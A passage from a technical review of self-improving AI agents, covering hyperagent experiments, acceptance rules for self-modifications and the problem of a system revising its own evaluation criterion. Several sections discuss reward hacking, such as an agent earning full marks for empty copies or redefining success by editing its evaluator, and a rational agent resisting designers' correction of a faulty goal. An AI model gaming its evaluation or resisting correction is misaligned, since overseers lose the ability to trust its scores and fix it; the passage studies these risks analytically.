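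The system first tests a child on ten papers. If the child judges at least one correctly, it gets the remaining 90 in the training set. In runs that also include robot tasks, the child must pass a similar first test on those tasks, or it receives no further tests in either area. The child then joins the archive if its code runs.

The meta agents also wrote code to record scores over time and to warn when a reviewer accepted or rejected nearly everything. Others made bold changes when many cycles remained and cautious ones near the end. Nobody had asked for these features, which are level-three changes because they affect how later hyperagents decide what to edit.

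The system still had fixed parts, including the language models, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues point out that every real system keeps something fixed, and that hyperagents leave less fixed by making the meta agent editable.

### Results in paper review and robot control

The November 2026 revision of the paper reports five runs per method, and each run lasted 100 cycles for these two tasks. In paper review, an agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it had to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The robot had to walk forwards during development, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

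The table gives the median score on tasks that the agents hadn't seen, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
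| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The editable meta agent did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks, but the zeros in paper review make the difference look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because the evaluation program couldn't read the format of its answers. Once the format is fixed, an agent that can't judge papers can still score about 0.5 by accepting almost all of them. One hyperagent accepted 99% of papers and scored 0.49. Only the further rise from about 0.5 to 0.71 reflects the evolved agents' skill at judging papers.

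The fixed meta agent failed to make even this repair in at least three of its five runs. This shows it was a poor editor, which isn't surprising, since its whole instruction was to modify any part of the code.

In the robot task, a one-line reward function that rewards height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, and scores 0.348. The best evolved agents usually wrote functions that made the robot jump, which is a better solution, but the median score was only 0.024 higher.

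The hand-customised DGM is a stronger baseline. The researchers rewrote its fixed step for suggesting improvements so that it suited the new tasks. This version scored lower than the hyperagents on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Five runs are too few to show that two methods are equally good, so the hyperagents may still have a real advantage.

The small number of runs also weakens the statistically significant results. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs of results. With five pairs, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. If the pairs were the five runs, the reported values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation.

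Making the meta agent editable brought no clear benefit in coding, where the DGM's assumption holds. Hyperagents raised the success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original DGM had raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. However, the hyperagents did this without instructions specific to coding.

### Moving the meta agent to a new task

A better task agent can score well even if the meta agent hasn't improved. To separate improvements in the two agents, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the first two tasks to a new task: grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The grader chose one of four grades for each solution, and its score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts.

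They chose which hyperagents to move by how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, not simply by the agent's own score. They multiplied each gain by 0.6 for every generation between the two agents, so a child that gained 0.2 counted for 0.12, and a grandchild with the same gain counted for 0.072. From each run, they moved the agent with the highest average of these discounted gains, as long as it had at least three descendants.

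In the new task, the meta agent stayed fixed for 50 cycles while it edited the task agent. The researchers measured the gain from the starting task agent to the best one the meta agent produced. They also moved each part separately, pairing it with the original version of the other.

| Part moved | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
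| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the strongest evidence that the hyperagents had improved at making programs. The worst run with an evolved meta agent gained 0.54, while the best run with neither part gained 0.13. Agents from the hand-customised DGM gained almost nothing on the new task, even though they had done well on the original tasks.

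The size of the gain needs the same caution as before, because the starting grader also scored zero for using the wrong format. One evolved grader's instructions included an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve the top grade. If that is right, always giving the top grade in the correct format would score about 0.35. The new task was also similar to paper review, since both involve reading a document and returning a label, so the experiment doesn't show whether the meta agents would do as well on a less similar task.

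The researchers then tested whether the improvements would keep accumulating by letting hyperagents edit both of their parts for 200 cycles on the grading task. Previous experience gave the hyperagents from the earlier tasks a faster start, but those that started from scratch had nearly caught up by the end. The first group reached 0.640 and the second reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't significant.

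In another run, the system improved ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Most of the gain came from better recognition of partly correct and almost correct solutions, though the grader made a few more mistakes on fully correct ones.

### Is level three better than a well-designed level two?

The comparison between editable and fixed meta agents isn't exactly a comparison between levels three and two, because even the fixed meta agent could rewrite the task agent's prompts and working methods, as well as its tools. In the experiments, the effect of making the meta agent itself editable depended on how good the meta agent was to begin with.

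Making the meta agent editable helped a great deal when the original was poor, but the advantage was small and uncertain when people had already adapted it to the task. A fairer test would give a carefully designed fixed meta agent as much computation as the hyperagents, and the same kinds of memory and performance records that they invented. Zhang and colleagues counted cycles rather than computation, and later hyperagents could call the language model more often in each cycle.

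Even if level three produces no better results, it can save human work. The hyperagents adapted to paper review and robot control without anyone rewriting their instructions, whereas the DGM needed a person to customise it. A run of 100 cycles used about 84 million tokens, including the tests. That would be worthwhile for a company with many different tasks, but perhaps not for one with a single task that its engineers already understand.

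Progress levelled off within a few hundred cycles, possibly because the tasks and tests stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a long-term motivation for their work as the possibility that improvement speeds up as a system gets better at improving itself, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't show this.

A system also may not need to keep its level-three abilities after it has found a good generator. On the grading task, evolved meta agents that stayed fixed for 50 cycles reached a median of 0.630, compared with 0.640 for those that could keep editing themselves for 200 cycles. For a task like this, designers could let a system revise its generator during development and then freeze the best version.

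For the file-keeping agent, this would mean letting it rewrite its planner on a test disk, examining the new planner, and installing it where the agent can't edit it. The agent could still write new programs and primitives for its users. If the users' needs later changed enough that the frozen planner worked poorly, the designers would have to unfreeze it and repeat the process.

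## How a system decides which changes to itself to keep

People can examine a new planner before they install it, but they cannot examine every change when a system proposes hundreds a day. Such a system needs an acceptance rule, a procedure for deciding whether to keep each change. The rule can rely on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | The system keeps a change if | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
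| Proof | it can prove that switching now beats searching on | Every change is an improvement, if the axioms are true |
| Reward history | reward has come faster since the change | None about the future |
| Benchmark score | the new version scores higher | None beyond that set of scores |
| Statistical test | chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain | A limit on bad changes, for a fixed mix of tasks |

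### Proof: the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, has the strictest rule. It runs an ordinary program that deals with the environment and, alongside it, a search for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine switches to a new program only when it finds a proof that

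expected utility of switching now > expected utility of searching on

The new program can replace any part of the software, including the proof search. The right-hand side accounts for any better program the machine might find later, so a new program has to do more than beat the current one.

This rule also governs programs that change other programs. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that all levels of such programs collapse into one, because a proof that a change is useful must cover every later change that the first one affects.

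If the axioms are true and the logic is sound, every switch raises expected utility. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need to know exactly what its environment will do. Finding an accurate model and a proof is difficult, though, and the machine ignores any change whose benefit it can't prove. For example, a new planner could save the file-keeping agent time on every folder it has ever handled, but the agent would still ignore the planner because those savings don't prove that switching would raise expected utility.

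### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A new version of a system will often need to prove things for itself. Suppose the file-keeping agent deletes a file only after proving, in a formal system T, that the deletion is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same policy. To approve the replacement, it could reason that the new version will delete a file only if T proves the deletion safe, and that whatever T proves is true. But the agent can't use T to prove the second claim.

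The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, and any consistent formal system T that can express ordinary arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Let P be the false statement "deleting the only copy of the report is safe". If the agent could prove in T that a proof of P would make P true, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove P, even though P is false. A system that proves only true statements can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove that statement. The agent would have to check every future deletion in advance, which a successor that can handle new situations is supposed to make unnecessary.

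Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying systems in 2013. It affects rewrites whose value comes from the successor's own future reasoning. The agent could still prove that a new copying routine gives the same results in less time, because that proof doesn't depend on anything the new version will prove later.

One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system. If we add to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true, an agent using the stronger system can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve one that uses an even weaker system. Starting ten such assumptions above T therefore allows only ten generations of successors.

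Other arrangements avoid running out of strength but can fail differently. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that a system that trusts its successors too much may put off a task forever. If the agent has to back up the report at some point, each version could prove that a later version will do it, and so not do it itself.

Another remedy uses probability instead of proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. But this property holds only in the limit of unlimited time, so it can't certify a particular rewrite today.

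To enforce a narrow rule, such as never deleting the last copy of a report, designers can keep a small checker outside the part of the system that changes. If the checker counts copies before every deletion, the system has to prove only that its successor can't bypass the checker, not that the successor reasons correctly. This protects the report but doesn't show that the new version is any better.

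### The problem of describing real machines

A proof also depends on how well the axioms describe the machine. Nivel and Thórisson wanted Ikon Flux to improve by experiment because there are no complete axioms for real hardware and operating systems. They added in 2009 that components changed so quickly that the industry would first need universal standards, which take at least twenty years to establish. They proposed that a system build partial models of its own parts and correct them from experience. For example, it could learn how its sensors normally behave and treat unusual readings as a possible fault.

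The proofs that language models now write don't remove this difficulty, because they concern single programs with precise specifications. A Gödel machine needs a theorem about how a rewrite will affect everything it does afterwards. If a full disk caused a copy to fail but the system reported success, the machine's axioms would be false, just as the action model of "copy" was.

### Reward history: the success-story algorithm

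The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs no axioms. Whenever the system changes itself, it records the time and its total reward so far, and saves what the change overwrites. Later it checks whether reward has come faster since each change.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂, …, vₖ be the times of the changes still in force, from oldest to newest. The system keeps all of them only if

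R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

The first fraction is the average reward per unit of time since the start, and each of the others is the average since one of the changes. If the inequality fails, the system undoes the latest change and checks again. It stops when the inequality holds or no changes remain.

Suppose the file-keeping agent earns one point for each file it archives correctly. It has 100 points after 100 hours, when it makes its first change, and 250 points after 200 hours, when it makes its second. After 300 hours it has 380 points. Its average is about 1.27 points per hour since the start, 1.40 since the first change and 1.30 since the second. The agent undoes the second change because the average since then is lower than the average since the first change. It keeps the first change because the average since then is higher than the average since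 the start.

The method counts the time the system spends learning, so a change that takes a long time to find must bring enough benefit to make up for that time. It also credits a change with the benefits of later changes it made possible. This suits level three, where the benefit of a better generator may appear only in the programs it later produces.

Its weakness is that it can't determine whether a change caused the reward that followed. If the users go on holiday and the agent archives only 10 files in the next 100 hours, its average since the start becomes 0.975 points per hour, compared with 0.967 since the first change. The agent then undoes that change too, although nothing was wrong with it. A busy period could likewise lead the agent to keep a harmful change. Undoing a change also restores only the software, not a report that the agent deleted in the meantime.

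### Benchmark scores

The simplest acceptance rule based on benchmark scores keeps a new version whenever it scores higher than the current one on a fixed set of tasks. Because both versions are tested on the same tasks, holidays and busy periods don't affect the comparison. The DGM and Hyperagents use benchmark scores to choose which versions to build on.

Small differences in score are often due to chance. Suppose the file-keeping agent succeeds on about half its tasks and each version attempts 200 of them. If the results are independent, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5. A version whose true success rate is 2 points lower than the original's would still score higher about a third of the time. Chance has a larger effect when the system picks from many versions. The highest-scoring of ten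 equally good versions would, on average, score about 5 points above its true success rate.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this rule wrongly accepts a change. Agents built on two language models revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, using three benchmarks of question answering and programming. The rule relied on 200 validation tasks, and the researchers used 300 other tasks to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. On average, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

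The agents' final test scores were still an average of 23.6 percentage points above their starting scores across the six combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 24.8 for the best rule in the study. A few large improvements evidently outweighed many small mistakes. Some of those mistakes may have been harmless changes that happened to score slightly lower on the 300 test tasks.

The loss was greater during the run than at the end. An agent's largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about 5 percentage points with the benchmark rule and less than 0.1 with the best rule. This may not matter in an experiment, because the researchers can go back to the best version, but it matters more for an agent that people are using throughout the run.

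### Statistical tests with an error budget

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system uses development data to pick a promising change. It freezes the old and new versions and decides how large a risk of error to allow before running both on newly drawn tasks. It keeps the change if a new version no better than the old one would be sufficiently unlikely to produce those results. The system must not be able to alter the test, the data or the record of past tests.

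A 5% risk on every test would soon add up, so the SGM has a budget for its whole life. With a total budget of 5%, the kth test could have a risk of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The risks never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance that the system ever keeps a change that is no improvement is at most 5%.

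Stricter tests need more evidence. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the new version is better by μ on average. If the test has an allowed risk of α, a standard method accepts the change with probability at least 1 − β when the number of paired tasks exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a 90% chance of accepting a gain of 5 percentage points, this requires about 9,500 tasks in the first test and 14,700 in the tenth. A gain of 1 point requires 25 times as many. Other statistical tests can use fewer tasks, but for all of them the number required rises steeply as the gain gets smaller.

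Wu and colleagues tested the SGM on a program that chose settings for numerical integration, using simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. When the program kept every change that passed a quick screening, it accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The SGM accepted no bad changes and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% risk for each change did just as well with fewer evaluations than the SGM. In this experiment, the benefit came from testing on fresh data, not from the lifetime budget.

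Wu and colleagues also applied the SGM to an image classifier, with 25,000 fresh comparisons per test. The first new version was 11.9 percentage points more accurate, and the SGM kept it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development, but the fresh comparisons showed no gain, so the SGM rejected it. Two decisions are too few to show how the method performs over a long run. In the revised paper, they no longer count two earlier successes, on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark and the LunarLander control task, as certified improvements, because the published bounds didn't support accepting them.

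Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the SGM with their 200 validation tasks. Each version had 900 opportunities to accept a change, and one accepted none while the other accepted three. This fits the sample-size formula, since 200 tasks are enough to confirm only a very large gain.

### Limiting the share of mistakes

Gao and colleagues' own rule, TRUST, allows some mistakes but limits their share among the accepted changes. It treats each test as a series of bets. The evidence for a change starts at 1, rises when the new version beats the old one on a task, and falls when it loses. The system keeps the change if the evidence reaches a threshold. If the change is unacceptable, the expected value of the evidence never exceeds 1, so the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Each acceptance lowers later thresholds, because one mistake is a smaller share of a larger number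 of accepted changes.

Only 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were not improvements. It accepted just 11% to 21% of the useful changes in each setting, but agents using it still made the largest average gain in the study.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the success rate by 10 percentage points or more. It also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation tasks. The researchers had to choose the size of this correction because they have no method for estimating it from data.

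### The two-gate rule

Agents usually propose a change to themselves after failing at something. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that testing only whether the change fixes that failure is not enough. In their system, an agent writes new rules for itself, and a separate program replays up to three failed cases and two protected cases under each new rule. The program rejects the rule if any measured score drops by 0.05 or more.

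Of the 383 rules that the program rejected after a replay, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. Some of this harm may have been due to chance, since the agents' behaviour varies. The researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how large the gain on failed tasks must be to outweigh such losses. Let Z be the share of tasks the current agent fails. If it fails a particular task a third of the time, that task counts as one-third failed. The change in average reward is

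gain = L + (1 − Z) × average change on successful tasks

Here L is the contribution from failed tasks, which equals Z times the average change on them. Now suppose the average size of the change on successful tasks is at most δ, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case all of it is loss, so

gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

The gain must therefore be positive if L > (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the file-keeping agent fails 20% of its tasks, so Z = 0.2, and its designers set δ = 0.02. L must then exceed 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Because failed tasks make up a fifth of all tasks, their average reward has to rise by more than 0.016/0.2 = 0.08. Out of 1,000 tasks, the new version could break 16 of the 800 that used to succeed, so it has to fix more than 16 of the 200 that used to fail.

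The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A change that fixes 10 failed tasks and breaks nothing is an improvement, yet its L is only 0.01.

### Sampling error

In practice, the system has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. The first gate requires the estimate of L to be at least a threshold τ, and the second requires the estimated change on successful tasks to be at most δ. To allow for sampling error, the threshold must satisfy

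τ > ε₁ + (1 − Ẑ + ε₂)(δ + ε₃)

where Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the largest likely errors in the estimates of L, Z and the change on successful tasks.

If these errors are 0.007, 0.002 and 0.01, the threshold in the example rises from 0.016 to about 0.031. The average reward on failed tasks then has to rise by about 0.155, almost twice as much as before.

Cai and colleagues' method needs about ln(2/β)/(2ε²) independent tasks to estimate the failure rate to within ε, with a probability β of a larger error. At 99% confidence (β = 0.01), that is about 26,500 tasks for an error of 0.01 and about 660,000 for an error of 0.002.

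The second gate also needs many runs of each task, because random variation looks like change. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on each task in the successful group. If we ran two identical copies once on every task, their results would differ on 9.5% of the tasks, far above the 2% allowed. Even if each copy ran 100 times on every task, the apparent change would average about 2.5%, and the gate would reject an identical version.

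Cai and colleagues tested a version of this rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Their agents made 288 attempts to produce a change, and the rule accepted two of them, using 48 validation tasks for each starting context. In a separate evaluation, between 26% and 39% of the attempts appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agents generated them. The researchers retested one rejected change and found that it raised the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. The rule had rejected it because the results on 48 tasks couldn't rule out a much smaller gain.

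The target in this experiment was L ≥ 0.05 with δ = 0.50. Under the two-gate condition, that target guarantees an overall gain only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment therefore shows how easily a cautious rule can miss useful changes, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

### The ceiling on further gains

As the agent improves, fewer failed tasks remain to fix. According to Cai and colleagues, the two-gate rule can accept a change only while the agent's average reward is below

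1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε is the combined measurement error for the failure rate and the change on successful tasks.

Suppose every task either succeeds or fails, so that fixing every failure would contribute Z. With perfect measurement, the rule accepts that change only if Z > (1 − Z)δ, or equivalently Z > δ/(1 + δ), which is about 0.0196 for δ = 0.02. Once the agent succeeds on more than about 98% of its tasks, the rule can't accept any change, even one that fixes every remaining failure and breaks nothing. With the errors in the earlier example, ε is 0.008 and the limit falls to about 97.3%.

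This ceiling exists partly because the rule treats the whole allowance δ as a loss. Cai and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts only measured losses, plus a margin for error. The alternative could accept a change that fixes half the remaining failures without causing new ones, even above the original ceiling.

The amount of evidence needed still rises as the agent improves. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the current average reward and the maximum of 1. The method they analyse needs roughly four times as many tasks, and four times as many runs of each task, whenever the gap halves. The SGM has the same difficulty. If an agent already succeeds on 99% of its tasks, no change can gain more than 1 percentage point, and confirming such a gain in the first test would take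 about 236,000 paired tasks by the earlier formula.

Wu and colleagues prove that if an SGM has a fixed lifetime budget and the evidence from any one test has a maximum strength, the expected number of changes it ever accepts is finite. To keep improving indefinitely, the SGM would need stronger and stronger evidence.

These statistical rules also measure only how well a new version does its tasks, not how well it will improve itself later. Cai and colleagues construct two systems that accept the same useful first change, but only one of them ever finds another improvement. A Gödel machine would have to account for this difference before switching to a new version, and the difference would eventually show up in the reward rate that the success-story algorithm uses.

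### When the tasks or the reward are wrong

The two-gate guarantee assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks. If the distribution shifts, Cai and colleagues subtract the size of the shift from the guaranteed gain. For example, if a change has a guaranteed gain of 0.01 and 3% of the task mix then shifts to different tasks, the average reward could fall by as much as 0.02.

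A change can itself shift the tasks the system receives. Once the file-keeping agent becomes better at archiving, its users may give it larger and messier folders. To keep the guarantee, the system would need to bound this shift before installing the change, when it hasn't yet seen any of the new tasks.

An average can also hide a serious loss for a small group. With δ = 0.02, a change could pass both gates even if it made the agent fail completely on a group that makes up 2% of the successful tasks. If those tasks were all the files with Arabic names, the people who owned the files would lose a service that had worked.

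A misleading reward can be worse, because the system selects changes that score well. Suppose the reward never differs by more than e from what the designers value. It could be e too high for the new version and e too low for the old one, so a measured gain of γ guarantees only a real gain of at least γ − 2e. If γ is 0.01 and e is 0.005, the real gain could be zero.

The limit e has to hold for every output the system could produce, not just typical ones. Suppose the file-keeping agent gets a full point for every file recorded as a copy, even an empty one. An empty copy is worth nothing, so e is 1 and the guarantee is useless. A generator that tries many changes may well find one that makes empty copies, since they are quick to produce and get full marks. Adding more test tasks wouldn't help, because the empty copies would pass those too.

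## Beyond level three: changing the criterion that judges changes

The agent's evaluation criterion, the measure of success that its acceptance rule applies, is faulty because it gives full marks for empty copies. A better criterion would give one point for each file the user can get back intact. This change is an ordinary repair if the designers make it, but if the agent makes it, there must be some way to judge whether the new criterion is better than the old one, and the agent might be able to change that too.

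Thórisson and colleagues hold that this regress stops somewhere but don't explain where. Computer scientists have tried to avoid a fixed top level either by stacking interpreters without end or by letting a program contain its own editor.

### A tower of interpreters

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and those programs normally can't change it. In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith described 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp in which they can. As Wand and Friedman explain in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, the interpreter of every 3-Lisp program is itself a 3-Lisp program with its own interpreter, so the interpreters form an infinite tower.

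*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (Jim des Rivières, 1983) explains how a program can run code at a higher level of this tower. A "reflective" procedure runs at the level of the interpreter. It receives the expression that the interpreter was about to process, the current values of the variables, and a function that represents the rest of the computation. In a 3-Lisp version of the file-keeping agent, a reflective "delete" could receive the request to delete the report before the file was deleted. If no other copy existed, it could skip the deletion and continue with the rest of the program.

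No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but above a certain level, each interpreter only runs the standard interpreter code one level below. Des Rivières calls these levels "boring". He puts the user's program at level 0 and its interpreter at level 1, and defines a program's degree of introspection, D, as the lowest level above which every level is boring. An ordinary program has D = 1. The agent with the reflective "delete" has D = 2, because some of its own code runs at level 1.

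A fixed program, G, can directly run any program with degree D = 1. Each copy of the interpreter between G and the user's program lowers the degree G must handle by one, so a program of degree n needs n − 1 copies. The degree may not be known in advance, so the simplest method starts with no copies and restarts with one more each time G detects that there are too few. A program without a finite degree would never finish.

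The regress therefore stops at G, which 3-Lisp programs can't rewrite. The language also rests on about 35 primitives, and its interpreter code doesn't expose error handling, input and output, or memory management. The tower gives programs access only to how they run, and it has no mechanism for deciding whether a change is an improvement.

### One program that contains its own editor

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding an editor for the editor only moves the problem up a level. Hyperagents need no separate top editor, because the meta agent can edit itself. But in the main experiments they couldn't edit the evaluation program, the tasks and their data, the language model, the method for choosing parents or the number of cycles.

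The researchers also ran the agents' code in isolated containers, with limits on time and memory and no general access to outside networks. They kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable. The evaluation program is the hardest of these parts to let agents change because, as *L3M* (2026) points out, an agent that can change its evaluator can raise its score by redefining success.

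### Editable parent selection

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit the method for choosing parents. Each run began with random selection. From then on, the newest agent's code chose the next parent, regardless of that agent's score.

The researchers ran each method five times. The table gives the average test score across paper review and robot reward design, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The starting agent scored 0.030.

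| Parent selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Hand-designed | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment shows that hyperagents can write a workable selection method, but it does not show that their method is better than random choice.

In every run, the agents soon replaced random selection with a version of the upper confidence bound method, which favours agents that score well or have had few children. In one version, an agent's priority was

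score + w × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where n is the number of its children, N is the total number of children in the archive, and w sets how strongly the system favours neglected agents. Some runs also raised w by 40% when the scores stopped varying much.

Suppose the agents in the archive have 20 children in total. One agent scores 0.6 and has nine children, while another scores 0.4 and has one. With w = 0.2, their priorities are 0.71 and 0.65, so the system chooses the first agent. If progress stalls and w rises twice, to 0.39, the priorities become 0.82 and 0.88, and the system chooses the second agent instead.

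Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evolved methods were too complex and sensitive to beat the hand-designed one. The evaluation program stayed fixed even in this experiment, so the agents could change how the search used scores but not the scoring criteria.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch draws this distinction more generally. A rule constrains how a system behaves, a modification mechanism changes rules, and an evaluation criterion selects or judges the changes. In the file-keeping agent, the order in which the planner tries actions is a rule. The code that rewrites the planner is a mechanism, and the points that determine whether the agent keeps the new planner are the criterion.

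He then defines four regimes by the deepest part that changes.

| Regime | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | The agent runs a stored backup program |
| Local | A low-level rule | It archives files after 30 days instead of 60 |
| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | It rewrites its planner |
| Evaluative | A criterion | It stops counting recorded copies and counts files it can restore |

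These regimes don't correspond exactly to the editorial's levels. A level-one agent that composes a plan, runs it once and forgets it stays in the fixed regime. The local regime includes parameter adjustments, which the editorial doesn't count as self-programming, and Koch has no separate regime for new primitives.

Level three clearly includes the structural regime. Letting hyperagents edit parent selection is one example. Rewriting the rule that every file must keep one copy is another, as long as that rule is only used to judge the programs the agent is about to run. It is less clear whether level three includes the evaluative regime, because the editorial defines level three as changing the principles behind levels one and two, while the criterion for accepting a new planner is a principle of level three itself.

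Koch also distinguishes blind changes from reflexive ones. A change is reflexive if the system has an internal representation of what it is changing and this representation helps cause the change. Depth and reflexivity are independent, so a system could change its own criterion blindly.

### Which criterion judges a new criterion?

Koch calls the main difficulty the "evaluative lock". If a system adopts a new criterion because it rates well under the old one, the old criterion is the new one's only justification. If the system relies on some other criterion, we have to state what that criterion is and how it relates to the old one.

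Suppose the file-keeping agent earns a point for every copy it makes, and its current version makes 100 empty copies an hour. A proposed version would check its work and make 90 good copies an hour. Under this old criterion, the agent rejects the proposal because its score would fall from 100 to 90. If the criterion counted files that users could restore, the score would rise from 0 to 90, and the agent would accept.

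The faulty criterion therefore prevents its own correction. The agent could correct the criterion if it already had a broader standard, such as minimizing user complaints. But it would then be judging the change by that standard, and would only have revised a measure it used to meet that standard.

Koch describes three ways a criterion could still change. The environment might alter it without anyone deciding to. A system might commit itself to an experience that will change its values in ways it can't foresee, as people sometimes do. An artificial system could test a new criterion on an isolated copy of itself and judge the results by its old one. In each case, any assurance that the change was good depends on a standard that stayed fixed while it was applied.

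This argument is hard to dispute, because choosing one criterion over another for a reason already requires a standard. But it doesn't show that one standard must stay fixed forever. The agent could use criterion A to revise criterion B one week and B to revise A the next, until neither resembled its original form. Koch allows for this, since he requires a standard to be stable only during each evaluation. The editorial may therefore be right that the regress stops for any given change, even if a system has no permanent top criterion.

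Small revisions of this kind could add up. If each new criterion must agree with the previous one on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, then after ten revisions the criterion could disagree with the original on as many as half of them. Keeping one criterion fixed would prevent this drift but also preserve any fault in that criterion.

### When a rational agent would change its own goal

An agent might also adopt a new criterion because it is easier to satisfy. Tom Everitt and colleagues studied this possibility in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using one model in which the agent's actions can change its future policy and another in which they can change its future utility function. Whether the agent adopts an easier criterion depends on how it values the future.

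Suppose the file-keeping agent gets 1 for each good copy and 0 for each bad one, and expects 90 good copies from the next 100 files. It could switch to a utility function that always gives 1. It would then have no reason to copy anything, so suppose it would stop. The table shows the total that each of three kinds of agent would expect.

| Agent | How it values the future | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
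| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 90 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, ignoring how the switch affects its behaviour | 90 | 90 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting its changed behaviour | 90 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent switches, the ignorant agent might switch because it sees no difference, and the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

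Their theorem about realistic agents also requires that the agent start with an optimal policy, and that its beliefs and utility function depend only on its ordinary actions and observations, not on the modification itself. Under these conditions, the agent may still rewrite itself, but every policy it later adopts chooses actions as good as the original policy's, judged by the original utility function. The theorem is about changes of policy, but a new utility function matters to a realistic agent only through the behaviour it leads to.

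Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that an agent will never change its utility function if it evaluates changes by that function and modifies itself only for a strict gain. He notes that this agrees with Schmidhuber's claim that a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one.

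The second condition rules out cases where other people respond to the agent's criterion. If users entrusted their files only to agents that valued privacy, an agent that valued only good copies might gain by coming to value privacy too, because it would then receive more files to copy. The optimality condition is even harder to meet, since no real agent predicts all the effects of changing itself. A practical system that keeps whichever change leads to the highest later score behaves like the hedonistic agent if the change can also alter the scoring.

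The theorem also applies to bad criteria. A realistic agent that values recorded copies, even empty ones, would resist a switch to valuing files that users can restore. Designers who want to correct such an agent later can't rely on its rationality to help them.

### Systems that revise their evaluators

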